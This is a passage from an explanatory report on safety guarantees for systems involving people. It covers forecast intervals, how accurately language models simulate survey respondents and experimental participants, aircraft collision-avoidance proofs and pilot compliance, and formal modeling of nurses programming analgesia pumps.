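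Howerton and her coauthors could compare the assumed vaccination rates with the actual ones. Three rounds also contained assumptions about restrictions and other measures to reduce contact, but the researchers lacked the data to check these because nobody was measuring how closely people followed the rules.

### Quantities with dependable bounds

The best-supported bound in this record is the joint forecast of deaths up to four weeks ahead, which covered 90% of outcomes instead of the intended 95%. The calculation for the ten-week wave assumed that misses were independent, but they came in clusters. A hospital network would therefore be more likely than the calculation implies to face several misses in a row, with too few beds each time.

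One remedy is to widen the intervals until they cover the right share of past outcomes. If errors follow a bell curve, an interval with 79% coverage must be about 1.6 times as wide to reach 95%, and one with 50% coverage about 2.9 times as wide. *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* describes a newer method whose actual coverage roughly matches its stated coverage for US cases one to four weeks ahead, though its widest intervals still cover slightly too little. Its developers tested it on waves that had already ended. Like a robot's safety margin based on recorded walks, such an interval is reliable only if the next wave resembles the earlier ones.

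In the Austrian test, the autoregression's typical error for quarterly inflation was about 0.3 points, whether it forecast one quarter or three years ahead. But the data ended in 2019, and an interval based on that error would have been much too narrow for the inflation that followed. For annual growth, the central forecast gives little warning of a recession, so a sound interval a year ahead has to be wide enough to include one.

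Arithmetic sets firmer limits than observed behavior does. In the Austrian model, every payment that leaves one account enters another, so the books balance whatever the agents decide. A verifier could prove this for a real payment system without modeling its customers. Such a proof would rule out money appearing from nowhere, but it would not rule out all the customers withdrawing their money on the same day.

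Weekly case numbers made the epidemic intervals easy to monitor, and the CDC's checks showed low coverage as early as November 2020. The agency kept publishing the case forecasts until December 2021, despite repeated failures. In the last set it posted, the actual numbers fell outside the 95% interval in most places at every horizon. A hospital system that relied on these intervals would have needed a rule for abandoning them after the first few misses, and enough spare beds to last until the rule took effect.

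## Language models that simulate people

Programmers of an agent-based model must write rules for every decision their simulated people make, and nobody has measured how well most of those rules describe real people. A large language model might replace the rules. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it about what people think and do, and researchers now use them in place of people in surveys and experiments. If a language model responded as real people do, it could serve as the human part of a world model.

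### Three ways to simulate a person

The simplest method is to put a demographic profile in the prompt. A researcher tells the model to answer as, for example, a 45-year-old Republican woman from Ohio, and repeats the question with many profiles that together match the population. Lisa Argyle and her colleagues showed that such prompts can reproduce overall patterns in American political surveys. Their work launched the idea of "silicon samples", according to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026).

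The second method gives the model far more information about one real person, such as the transcript of a long interview or their answers to hundreds of questions. The result is often called a digital twin.

The third method changes the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on records of what people answered or chose in experiments. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, which improved the model's predictions even for studies that were not in its training data.

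### Predicting averages

In a survey experiment, some participants read a message and others don't, and the effect of the message is the difference between the two groups' average answers. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate both groups in 70 such experiments on Americans. Across 476 effects, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as high as for human forecasters. In the version later published in *Nature*, the correlation stayed high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't just recalling published results. Correlations were lower in 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once, but pooled expert forecasts did no better.

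Predictions can correlate perfectly with the true effects even if they are all five times too large. The *Nature* version found that the model systematically overestimated effects. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), whose current version uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reports five experiments run on both people and simulations of them. The simulated effects were typically 8.2 times too large when the simulations used demographic profiles, and 4.9 times too large when they used detailed personal information. Because the number of participants a study needs grows with the inverse square of the effect, a researcher who relied on the better simulation would recruit about 1/24 of the participants needed.

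Results for opinion polls were similarly mixed. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to rate 11 social and political groups as different people would. Its average ratings were close to those in a large American election survey, but many people had already published opinions on those groups. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Using newer models didn't help. They published the results with Verasight, a firm that sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the outcome. The Pew Research Center, which also surveys real people, reached a similar conclusion from its own test in September 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith,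 2026) reports that synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults.

Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, a skeptical essay, points out that a poll can be a measurement of opinion or a forecast of an election, and that a forecaster doesn't have to talk to anyone. The forecast then has to be judged by its accuracy. In 14 US Senate races in November 2026, synthetic polls had a typical error of 8.3 points in the margin between the two parties, compared with 6.4 points for averages of real polls from the same day, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*

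Much simpler programs can also do about as well as language models. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) scored 37 models on how closely their survey answers resembled people's. The best model scored 0.81. A copula, a standard statistical method that imitates the spread and correlations in other people's answers, scored 0.82, and real answers from the same people scored 0.89. The paper supports using language models to guess the direction of an effect before a study, but not to replace the participants.

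### Predicting individuals

Park and his coauthors built an AI interviewer that talked with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys and played five games for real money, such as dividing a sum between themselves and a stranger. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again, which showed how consistent their answers were. The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5 predict each person's answers from input that did not include the questions it had to predict.

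| Prediction based on | Correct answers to 150 survey questions | Average error in the games (scale from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.39 |
| The sample's most common answer (in games, its average) | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| Interview and survey answers, with a smaller model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% | 0.24 |
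| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

Predictions based on a demographic profile were barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. Using the interview and survey together closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, and fine-tuning closed almost four fifths. However, decision trees, a much older technique, reached 72.6% after training on other participants' answers to the same questions.

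None of this helped much with the games, the only part in which participants' choices cost or earned them money. Claude's predictions had about as much error as predicting the average. The fine-tuned model had a smaller error, but it predicted the same answer for nearly everyone, so its predictions hardly distinguished generous people from selfish ones. Safety proofs are mostly about what people do, so this failure matters more than the success with survey questions.

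The largest test of digital twins was less encouraging, even for attitudes. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used existing twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as their attitude to hiring algorithms. Accuracy was 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. The twins scored 0.748, simulations based only on demographics 0.746, a model given no information about the person 0.734, and random answers 0.629. Even the twins' average answers were off by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error of a survey of ten people.

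The twins were somewhat better at ranking people. Their answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with the real ones, compared with 0.15 for demographic simulations. Ranking can improve even when accuracy doesn't. For example, if two people rate themselves 2 and 4, twins that answer 3 and 5 rank them correctly, but each answer is off by 1, just as it would be if both twins answered 3.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap. Park and colleagues mostly predicted answers to a long-running social survey about work, religion and politics, and their interviews covered many of the same topics. The transcripts contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answers to roughly four in ten more. Peng and colleagues asked about new material. They also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but neither did better overall than GPT-4.1, the older model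 they started with.

The newest results also suggest that a low average error can be misleading. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026) tested whether models could predict people's personality scores from text those people had written. Many of the models mostly predicted scores typical of people in general, which gives a small error for most people but little information about any particular person.

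### Centaur and choices in experiments

The best-known fine-tuned model is Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), whose paper *Centaur* later appeared in *Nature*, collected 160 psychology experiments with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. They wrote out each experiment as text, including what each participant saw and chose, and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 on the choices of 90% of the participants. They trained only a set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the model.

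For the remaining participants, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each choice a person made. The score is the average negative logarithm of that probability, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.56 for specialized psychological models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of about 64% for the actual choice, and 0.56 to about 57%. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one of the experiments that had one.

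Centaur also did better than competing models in some new situations. Its training data included a task about spaceships looking for treasure, and it still predicted choices well when the story was changed to magic carpets. It also handled a gambling task with three options after training only on a version with two. On logic problems, which were not in its training data, it improved on Llama, but the typical probability it assigned to the actual response was only about 19%.

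Critics dispute whether this amounts to a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur contains no account of how people think, and that the same method would fit almost any data with regular patterns, including data not produced by people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly criticizes inferring humanlike processes from humanlike output. A safety proof doesn't need a theory of the mind if it has a reliable limit on behavior. But an explanation of why people behave as they do is one of the few reasons to expect the same behavior under new conditions. Economists hoped their models with deep parameters would offer that kind of explanation. Without one, developers can only point to the new conditions in which the model has already worked. When Peng and colleagues used Centaur as the basis for their twins, it did worse than an ordinary GPT model, perhaps because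 Centaur is built on an older Llama model or because of how they formatted the questions.

### How simulated people differ from real ones

Simulated people are too similar to each other. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins' answers varied less than real people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. In Park and colleagues' study, the spread of answers was 70% of the real spread for simulations based on demographic profiles and 87% for those based on interviews and surveys. Differences between demographic groups, however, tend to be too large. In Pew's chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), synthetic respondents exaggerated these differences and made some opinions look nearly universal.

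*When Synthetic Users Fail* cites evidence that models' answers can also change with the order or labels of the options, which shouldn't matter. A model may also draw on little more than the wording of the questions. Someone who agrees that "taxes are too high" will probably agree with a similarly worded statement, so a program can predict the second answer by measuring how similar the two sentences are. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) compared three language models with two such programs. The language models generally did better, but in one case the simple programs matched them when only 20% of the human answers were known.

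A model's training data may also include the experiment being simulated. *Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies* therefore requires that the training data contain nothing from that experiment, but acknowledges that this is hard to ensure. Peng and colleagues found an example in the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option. Their twins showed a strong default effect in a classic, widely published experiment, but none in a new one designed to test the same thing.

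Simulated people are also too rational. Peng's simulated twins tended to give correct answers to factual questions that their human counterparts got wrong. In Park and colleagues' games, the simulated players chose the most profitable option too often, and neither interviews nor fine-tuning made them more realistic. Simulations are therefore a poor way to test whether people will follow their incentives under a new rule, because simulated people may do so where real people would not.

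Jacy Reese Anthis, a researcher who defends the method, conceded in July 2025 that simulated answers are often biased, too uniform or too eager to please, and that they generalize badly to new settings, but said another year of work could bring substantial improvements (Stanford University, 2025). His forecast was partly right for predicting individuals. Given demographic profiles, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the person 61% of the time and with a simulation given no information about the person 75% of the time. Given interviews and surveys, it agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64% of the time. The interviews and surveys also roughly halved most of the distortions Park and colleagues measured.

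More computing power should help with some of the remaining problems. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested 85 small models, which differed mainly in size and training compute, and 35 larger ones. Predictions of opinions and of most experimental choices improved steadily with scale. Improvement was slower for groups that rarely appear in English web text and for forecasts of changes in a person's life over several years. Scale did not improve predictions of some human habits, including risk aversion, the preference for a safe gain over a gamble that pays more on average. The models were much smaller than today's best, so this might change. But Park and colleagues found that a current frontier model was also too rational, and their demographic simulations narrowed the spread of answers more with Claude Opus 5.5 than with the older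 GPT-4o.

### From most people to everyone

Language models can often predict averages on familiar topics, and with enough personal information they have made real progress in predicting individuals' survey answers. None of these studies attempts the separate task of bounding the worst case, which a guarantee covering everyone needs.

Suppose a future model correctly predicts what 99.9% of pedestrians will do when a delivery robot approaches, which would be far more accurate than any result so far. A robot that meets 2,000 people a day would still meet about two whose behavior the model got wrong, and the 99.9% accuracy places no limit on what those two might do.

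The usual scores barely change when a model occasionally assigns a tiny probability to a choice that someone actually makes. If Centaur had given one in every 1,000 choices a probability of one in a million, its average score would have risen from 0.44 to about 0.45, still far better than the specialized models' average of 0.56 (lower is better). But it would have assigned that probability to more than 10,000 of the 10.7 million choices in the data.

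Too little variation among simulated people makes the problem worse. Suppose designers use them to estimate how long users take to react to an alarm, and choose a limit that only one simulated person in a million exceeds. If reaction times follow a bell curve and the simulation has the right average but only 87% of the real spread, about 18 real people in a million will exceed the limit. With 70% of the real spread, about 440 will. The 87% and 70% figures come from survey answers. Nobody knows whether simulations would understate the spread of reaction times as much, but designers can't assume they wouldn't.

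### Uses in a safety argument

Simulations can make a study of real people cheaper without replacing them. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, study ways to do this in experiments. In the basic version, a researcher surveys a few hundred people, simulates those same people and many others, and calculates

estimate = average simulated answer + average of (real answer − simulated answer)

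where the second average covers only the people who really took part. If 62% of all simulated people say yes, but among the participants the simulation gives 60% and the true figure is 55%, the estimate is 57%. A poor simulation makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Researchers can also give the simulation less weight when it is poor, but then it doesn't save much. With a correlation of 0.20 between simulated and real answers, the best weighting reduces the number of participants needed by at most about 4%, while a correlation of 0.7 would cut it by almost half.

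A similar correction works for individual predictions. The conformal method that turned 99 recorded walks into a safety margin for a robot works with forecasts from any source, including a language model. A better model would allow a smaller margin. The guarantee would still cover only a stated share of people, such as 95%, and only while the people the robot meets behave like those in the recordings.

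Simulations may be most useful for finding counterexamples. Designers of the delivery robot could ask a language model for a thousand things a person might do in a corridor, and test the robot's controller against each. One simulated pedestrian might walk backward while filming a friend, and another might sprint after a ball. If the robot hits the simulated runner, the designers only have to check that a real person could run that fast. Because the proof has to cover every possible behavior, they don't need to know how often people do this, or to have a representative sample. They can ask for strange behavior directly, which partly makes up for the models' tendency to produce typical people.

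A list of possible human behaviors generated by a language model can help designers decide which behaviors to include in a nondeterministic model of people. Adding a behavior that never happens only makes the nondeterministic model less precise, but leaving out a real one can make it unsound, and there is no guarantee that the language model's list is complete. Simulating a thousand people without a collision is therefore weak evidence that a robot is safe. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one person in a million breaks an assumption, designers would have to observe about three million real people, chosen at random, and see no exceptions.

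## Aircraft collision avoidance and the pilot who must respond

Radar stations record how pilots respond to collision warnings, so researchers don't have to simulate the pilots. There is also a machine-checked proof that the warnings prevent collisions if pilots respond in a certain way. Comparing the recorded responses with the response assumed in the proof shows how often that assumption held.

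The warnings come from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), an onboard device that tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. It is the last layer of protection, after flight planning and air traffic control, and mostly operates in the final minute before a possible collision. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that jet traffic has grown eightfold since 1970, while the risk of a mid-air collision has fallen by a factor of nearly 100, to about one per 650 million flight hours. Experts widely regard TCAS as an important reason for the safety gains of the last three decades.

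### How TCAS and ACAS X choose an advisory

TCAS projects the paths of both aircraft, assuming constant velocity. If they would soon pass too close to each other, it issues a traffic alert, which helps the pilots spot the other aircraft. If the threat grows, it issues a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb. These advisories concern only vertical speed.

To choose an advisory, TCAS calculates where a standard climb and a standard descent would take the aircraft by the moment of closest approach, and picks the direction that gives more vertical distance from the other aircraft. It then compares the advisories in that direction and issues the mildest one that gives enough distance, for example 400 feet. Both calculations model the pilot as doing nothing for five seconds and then changing the aircraft's vertical speed at a constant rate. In the international standard, this rate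 is a quarter of the acceleration of gravity.

The rules in TCAS are hard to modify without side effects, and they have produced many unnecessary alerts as traffic has grown denser. The US Federal Aviation Administration therefore developed a successor, ACAS X. Its designers modeled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to next states with given probabilities. They assigned a large penalty to a near collision and a small one to each advisory. A computer then calculated the expected score of every advisory for a grid of possible encounters and stored the results in a table. In flight, ACAS X looks up the current situation in the table, interpolates between grid points, and generally issues the advisory with the best score.

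This method balances safety against disturbing the pilots, so a good average score doesn't guarantee that a particular advisory will work.

### A proof with a pilot in it

*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) identifies when an ACAS X advisory is certain to prevent a near collision. A hybrid system models discrete decisions, such as issuing a new advisory, together with continuous motion. Stefan Mitsch worked on both this paper and the proof about the robot and the pedestrian, and both teams checked their proofs with the same kind of theorem prover.

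Two aircraft have a near mid-air collision if they come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. In simplified notation, the central formula is

safe start → [(advise; a := any; fly)*] (|r| > 500 or |h| > 100)

where r and h are the horizontal and vertical distances in feet. The part before the arrow requires that the first advisory is safe in the situation where the encounter begins. The round brackets describe one round of the encounter, and the star allows any number of rounds. The square brackets mean that what follows must hold however the choices inside them turn out. The last part says that there is no near collision.

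In each round, the system may keep its advisory or issue another one that is safe in the current situation. It may also issue no advisory if a safe one will still be available at its next decision. The pilot then chooses an acceleration a, and both aircraft fly on.

The pilot's choice is nondeterministic, like the pedestrian's velocity in the robot proof. For up to five seconds after an advisory, she may even accelerate in the wrong direction, up to a limit. After that, an instruction to climb restricts her to flights with

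v ≥ v_target or a ≥ g/4

where v is her rate of climb and v_target the rate in the advisory. She must either be climbing fast enough already or be speeding up by at least g/4. She may also climb faster than the advisory requires, and vary her acceleration as she likes. A single inequality is enough for this behavior bound because the pilot has only one thing to do, whereas a nurse programming a pump can go wrong at many different steps.

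Jeannin and colleagues proved that no near collision happens as long as the system issues only safe advisories and the pilot stays within this bound. They defined "safe" using the slowest response the bound allows. For a climb advisory, every other permitted response takes the aircraft higher, so if the other aircraft, called the intruder, stays far enough below the slowest path or to the side of it, it is safe whichever permitted response the pilot makes. The intruder positions that meet this condition form the advisory's safe region.

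The theorem also assumes that there is only one intruder, that it keeps a constant vertical speed, and that both aircraft fly straight when seen from above. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions weaken the guarantee. Some advisories require more of the pilot. Under the ACAS X specification, a pilot told to strengthen a climb she has already begun has only three seconds to respond and is expected to accelerate at g/3.

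### Where the table and the theorem disagreed

The theorem doesn't show that ACAS X always issues safe advisories, so Jeannin and colleagues compared the safe regions with the table in a development version of ACAS X. They checked 648 billion combinations of positions, speeds and previous advisories, which took about eight days on a 480-core cluster. They counted a counterexample whenever the table's advisory failed the safety condition but another advisory met it.

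The researchers found about 15 billion counterexamples among some 196 billion situations with no previous advisory in force. Many were false alarms, because ACAS X often begins with a mild advisory, or none, and strengthens it only if necessary. They therefore tested a weaker condition as well, which allows an advisory if a later one can still prevent the near collision. This left between 32 and 899 million counterexamples, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations.

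In one of the original counterexamples, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. The intruder is 600 feet higher and 4,000 feet away horizontally, descending at 1,500 feet per minute and closing at 200 feet per second. If both continue, they reach the same altitude after about ten seconds, while still some 1,900 feet apart horizontally, and later pass about 560 feet apart vertically. But the table's advisory was "do not climb." A pilot who obeyed at once and leveled off at g/4 would be only about 30 feet below the intruder when they met, unless a later advisory changed her course. The developers of ACAS X had found the same fault in simulations and were already correcting it.

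This comparison tested the table more thoroughly than simulated flights could, but it wasn't a full verification. It covered only the grid points, not the interpolated values between them, and it assumed that the system knew both aircraft's positions and speeds exactly.

### What a late response costs

Suppose an aircraft and an approaching intruder are both flying level at the same altitude. Twenty-five seconds before the closest approach, the aircraft's pilot gets an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. Accelerating upward at g/4, she reaches this rate in 3.1 seconds and gains 39 feet in that time. After that, she gains 25 feet every second.

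| Pilot begins to respond | Height gained by the closest approach |
|---|---|
| after 5 seconds | about 460 feet |
| after 12 seconds | about 285 feet |
| after 18 seconds | about 135 feet |
| never | none |

A pilot who takes 12 seconds to respond violates the proof's assumption, so the theorem does not apply to her. She is still safe in this encounter, because she gains almost three times the 100 feet she needs. If she responds after 18 seconds, she gains just enough, but if she never responds, the aircraft stay on a collision course.

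The proof also allows for much worse behavior during the first five seconds than the table does. Jeannin and colleagues tried several limits on how hard the pilot may accelerate in the wrong direction, up to g/2. At that limit, the initially level aircraft could be descending at over 4,800 feet per minute when she starts to comply, and it would still be about 390 feet below its original altitude at closest approach. They concede that this maneuver may be unrealistic. A lower limit would make more advisories provably safe, but the proof would then not cover a crew that had just begun a steep descent.

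### What pilots did

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) of EUROCONTROL, the European organization for air traffic management, compared pilots' responses with this standard. They used a year of radar data from the busy airspace over western and central Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours and over a million cases in which two aircraft were near each other. From these data, they examined 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, long enough for a pilot to react.

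The first edition of their report, from 2020, found that pilots followed only 38% of the advisories and flew opposite to another 34%. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint reminder from the international federations of pilots and air traffic controllers, repeated these figures and called the trend alarming.

But the original scoring method was strict. It compared the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed the advisory required, regardless of the aircraft's earlier motion. A level aircraft whose pilot takes five seconds to react and then accelerates at g/4 falls just short of 1,500 feet per minute by that time. An aircraft that was descending fast may still be going down, and the method could count it as flying opposite to the advisory even if the pilot was already pulling up.

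Later editions added a second method, which gives a pilot credit if she has changed her vertical speed as much as a five-second delay and an acceleration of g/4 allow. It counts a response as opposite only if she has changed speed in the wrong direction. The final edition, 2.2, gives these results:

| Response | Original method, after 8 seconds | Original method, after 12 seconds | Second method, after 8 seconds | Second method, after 12 seconds |
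|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| No response | not counted separately | not counted separately | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

Neither method could score 144 of the advisories, because the radar messages didn't include the speed limits those advisories set. The second method's overall figures cover 894 advisories after eight seconds and 803 after twelve.

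The 34% of opposite responses therefore seems to result largely from the scoring. Michalski and Drozdowski also suspect that the original method overcounts them, though they would need data recorded on board to be sure. The second method is closer to the assumption in the proof, which sets only a minimum response and so also allows excessive ones. Adding the excessive responses to the advisories that pilots followed gives 59% after eight seconds, so roughly four in ten responses broke the assumption.

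Pilots did much worse when they had to climb or descend than when they had to level off. By the second method, they were following only 30% of climb advisories and 34% of descend advisories after eight seconds. In 22 cases, a level aircraft was told to climb, as in the example above. After eight seconds, two of the pilots were following the instruction, four were responding too weakly, 15 showed no detectable response and one was going the wrong way. The sample is small, but these results fall far short of a bound that every pilot is supposed to meet.

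The weaker safety condition relies on a second advisory to correct the first, so it matters how pilots respond to later advisories. In 29 cases, the second advisory told pilots to climb or descend, sometimes more steeply than the first or in the opposite direction. Pilots were following nine of these advisories after eight seconds, as judged by the original, stricter method.

### Why most ignored advisories are harmless

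The radar updated its tracks only every four seconds, so Michalski and Drozdowski couldn't determine exactly when an advisory appeared. Smoothing in the tracking software can also distort the measured vertical speeds. A pilot who began to climb shortly before the eight-second mark might therefore appear not to have responded.

The study also didn't investigate why pilots failed to comply. A common explanation is that they can see the other aircraft and judge that there is no danger. This should happen mostly at low altitudes, where aircraft approach each other more slowly, but compliance was also poor at higher altitudes.

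About 65% of the advisories were instructions to level off. These typically occur when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly toward its assigned altitude and another aircraft is flying 1,000 feet beyond that altitude. TCAS projects the climb or descent forward at its current rate and predicts a collision, even though the crew already plans to level off. In one such case, the pilot took more than 20 seconds to comply, and the two aircraft still passed each other 952 feet apart vertically.

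Ignoring a climb advisory is more dangerous. Michalski and Drozdowski looked at encounters in which the aircraft passed within a nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. After climb advisories, the average vertical distance was 625 feet when pilots complied and 297 feet when they didn't respond. The smallest vertical distance without a response was 24 feet, although the aircraft may have been far apart horizontally. Only two pilots in this comparison complied and 17 didn't respond, so the averages are rough.

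### Modeling slow and unresponsive pilots

One way to handle poor compliance is to replace the fixed delay with a statistical model of how pilots respond. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) calls the fixed pilot model a major weakness of TCAS. It cites an earlier study in which 64% of pilots complied only partly and 23% maneuvered in the opposite direction, though some of that 23% may have been flying by sight. The paper attributes poor compliance to frequent false alarms combined with pilots' own goals, so its pilot model includes an assumption about their incentives.

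A realistic model can't assume that pilots are equally likely to respond in every encounter. In the European data, pilots followed 40% of climb advisories if they were already climbing but only 9% if they were level. The model would also need to account for whether pilots respond more reliably when the danger is real. If following an advisory always prevented a collision, ignoring it never did, and pilots ignored 24% of climb advisories regardless of the danger, these advisories could reduce the risk by a factor of about four at most. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS reduces the risk by a factor of about eight even if only one aircraft has it. The 24% and the factor of eight could both be right if pilots mostly ignore advisories when there is no real danger, or if many respond late but still in time to avoid a collision.

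Designers can use such a model to improve the average outcome, but the guarantee then becomes a probability that depends on the data. Warning slow pilots earlier also causes more false alarms, which may lead pilots to take the next advisory less seriously.

### When the other pilot maneuvers

On July 1, 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. An air traffic controller had told the crew of a Tupolev airliner to descend. TCAS then instructed them to climb and instructed the crew of the other aircraft, a Boeing 757, to descend. The Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. *AIRHILT* (2025), a paper about detecting conflicts between aircraft, cites the accident as a reason why TCAS advisories must always take precedence over a controller's instructions.

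The Boeing crew complied with their advisory. The assumption that failed on their side was that the other aircraft would keep a constant vertical speed.

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) drops this assumption. It treats the encounter as a game in which the intruder's pilot can choose a new vertical acceleration, up to a limit c, and in some versions can also turn. Within these limits, the intruder may do whatever makes a collision most likely. The paper proves that if the encounter starts in a suitable safe region, the other pilot always has a maneuver that avoids a near collision.

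This theorem covers more of the intruder's possible behavior but gives a weaker guarantee about the pilot who receives the advisory. Jeannin and colleagues showed that every response within their bound is safe, while the game proof shows only that a safe response exists. The limit c is necessary because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft. Proofs about automated cars similarly need limits on other drivers' braking.

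The stronger guarantee requires more airspace. In the example with the level aircraft, the pilot gains about 460 feet if she responds after five seconds. An intruder that can accelerate upward at g/32 gains up to 314 feet in the 25 seconds, leaving nearly 150 feet between them. At g/16, it can gain 628 feet and reach her altitude, so the same advisory is provably safe only if the intruder starts at least 270 feet below her. Issuing the advisory earlier would not help, since the intruder would also have more time to climb.

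Aircraft at neighboring cruising altitudes are normally 1,000 feet apart. An intruder that accelerates at g/16 could close that gap to 100 feet in about 30 seconds. To be provably safe against such maneuvers, the system would have to disturb pilots in ordinary traffic, or controllers would have to keep aircraft farther apart. The proof that assumes the intruder holds a constant vertical speed avoids both outcomes because it rules out what the Tupolev crew did.

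### Letting the autopilot respond

The most direct remedy for slow pilots is to let the autopilot fly the advisory. Airbus has offered this function since 2009. If the autopilot starts to climb after one second, the aircraft in the example gains about 560 feet instead of 460. More importantly, engineers can test an autopilot's delay and acceleration before the aircraft enters service. The bound on the pilot's response becomes a requirement for the autopilot, which a manufacturer can check far more reliably than the reactions of thousands of crews.

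If both autopilots had followed the collision avoidance advisories over Überlingen, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. Automating only one aircraft would not have been enough if the other crew still followed the controller.

Automation also removes the pilot's chance to reject a bad advisory. In the counterexample where the table ruled out climbing, an autopilot would have leveled off as instructed and brought the aircraft within about 30 feet of the intruder's altitude, unless a later advisory corrected the mistake. A pilot who saw the other aircraft might have kept climbing. However, pilots may also reject good advisories, and the European data suggest that they often don't respond in time to advisories to climb or descend.

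Even with an automatic response, the proof relies on the assumption that the crew will leave the system on and not override it. In a sample of 122,068 airline flights over 14 days, Michalski and Drozdowski found that TCAS was not operating on 1.4% of flights. On another 0.6%, it was in a mode that gives traffic alerts but no resolution advisories. They attribute most of the latter cases to crews selecting the wrong mode.

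## Medical pumps and the modeling of operator error

A limit on delay and acceleration can't describe setup errors, such as a crew selecting the wrong mode. A proof about a device that people program needs a description of the steps an operator should take and the ways she might get them wrong. Researchers have developed detailed descriptions of this kind for pumps that deliver pain medication.

A patient-controlled analgesia pump lets hospital patients give themselves doses of a painkiller. A nurse first programs the pump with a prescription, which sets the size of each dose and the minimum delay between doses. If the nurse enters too short a delay, the patient may get an overdose.

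### Searching every state

Bolton and Bass (2009), in *Building a Formal Model of a Human-interactive System*, used model checking to study one such pump, the Baxter Ipump. A model checker is a program that searches every state a model can reach. A state is one combination of values for everything in the model, such as the message on the display, the digits entered so far and the step the nurse has reached. If the program finds a state that violates the requirement being checked, it returns a counterexample, which lists the steps that led to that state. If it searches every reachable state and finds no violation, it has proved that the model meets the requirement.

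The search runs automatically, whereas experts have to guide a theorem prover. But adding two settings with 100 possible values each can multiply the number of states in a model by 10,000. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu's *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (2013) describes this "state explosion" as one of the method's major challenges.

Bolton and Bass planned their model in five parts: the operator's goal, her task, the interface, the pump's internal automation and the surroundings. Her goal was to enter a given prescription, and the interface had a display and eight buttons. They left out the surroundings because hospitals keep temperature and humidity fairly stable.

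The first version was too large to search, even though it had no task model yet and let the operator press any button at any time. Preparing it took more than 24 hours, and then the search ran out of memory. Bolton and Bass removed the choice of units, the security code, the alert for an unattended pump and several other functions. The smaller model took 5.9 hours to produce an example of a correctly entered prescription.

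*Using Task Analytic Behavior Modeling, Erroneous Human Behavior Generation, and Formal Methods* (Bolton, 2010) reports that checking a safety requirement still exhausted the computer's memory. Bolton therefore reduced the pump to its most basic functions, with only a dose and a delay to enter. This left 99 possible doses and five possible delays, or 495 prescriptions.

### The nurse's task as a model

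A task model is a formal description of the steps an operator takes to reach a goal with a device. Bolton based his on the pump's manual and training materials. In simplified form, the part for entering the delay is:

When the display asks for the delay,

1. change the value until it matches the prescription, by pressing Up (to change a digit), Left or Right (to move to another digit) or Clear (to return to zero)
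2. press Enter

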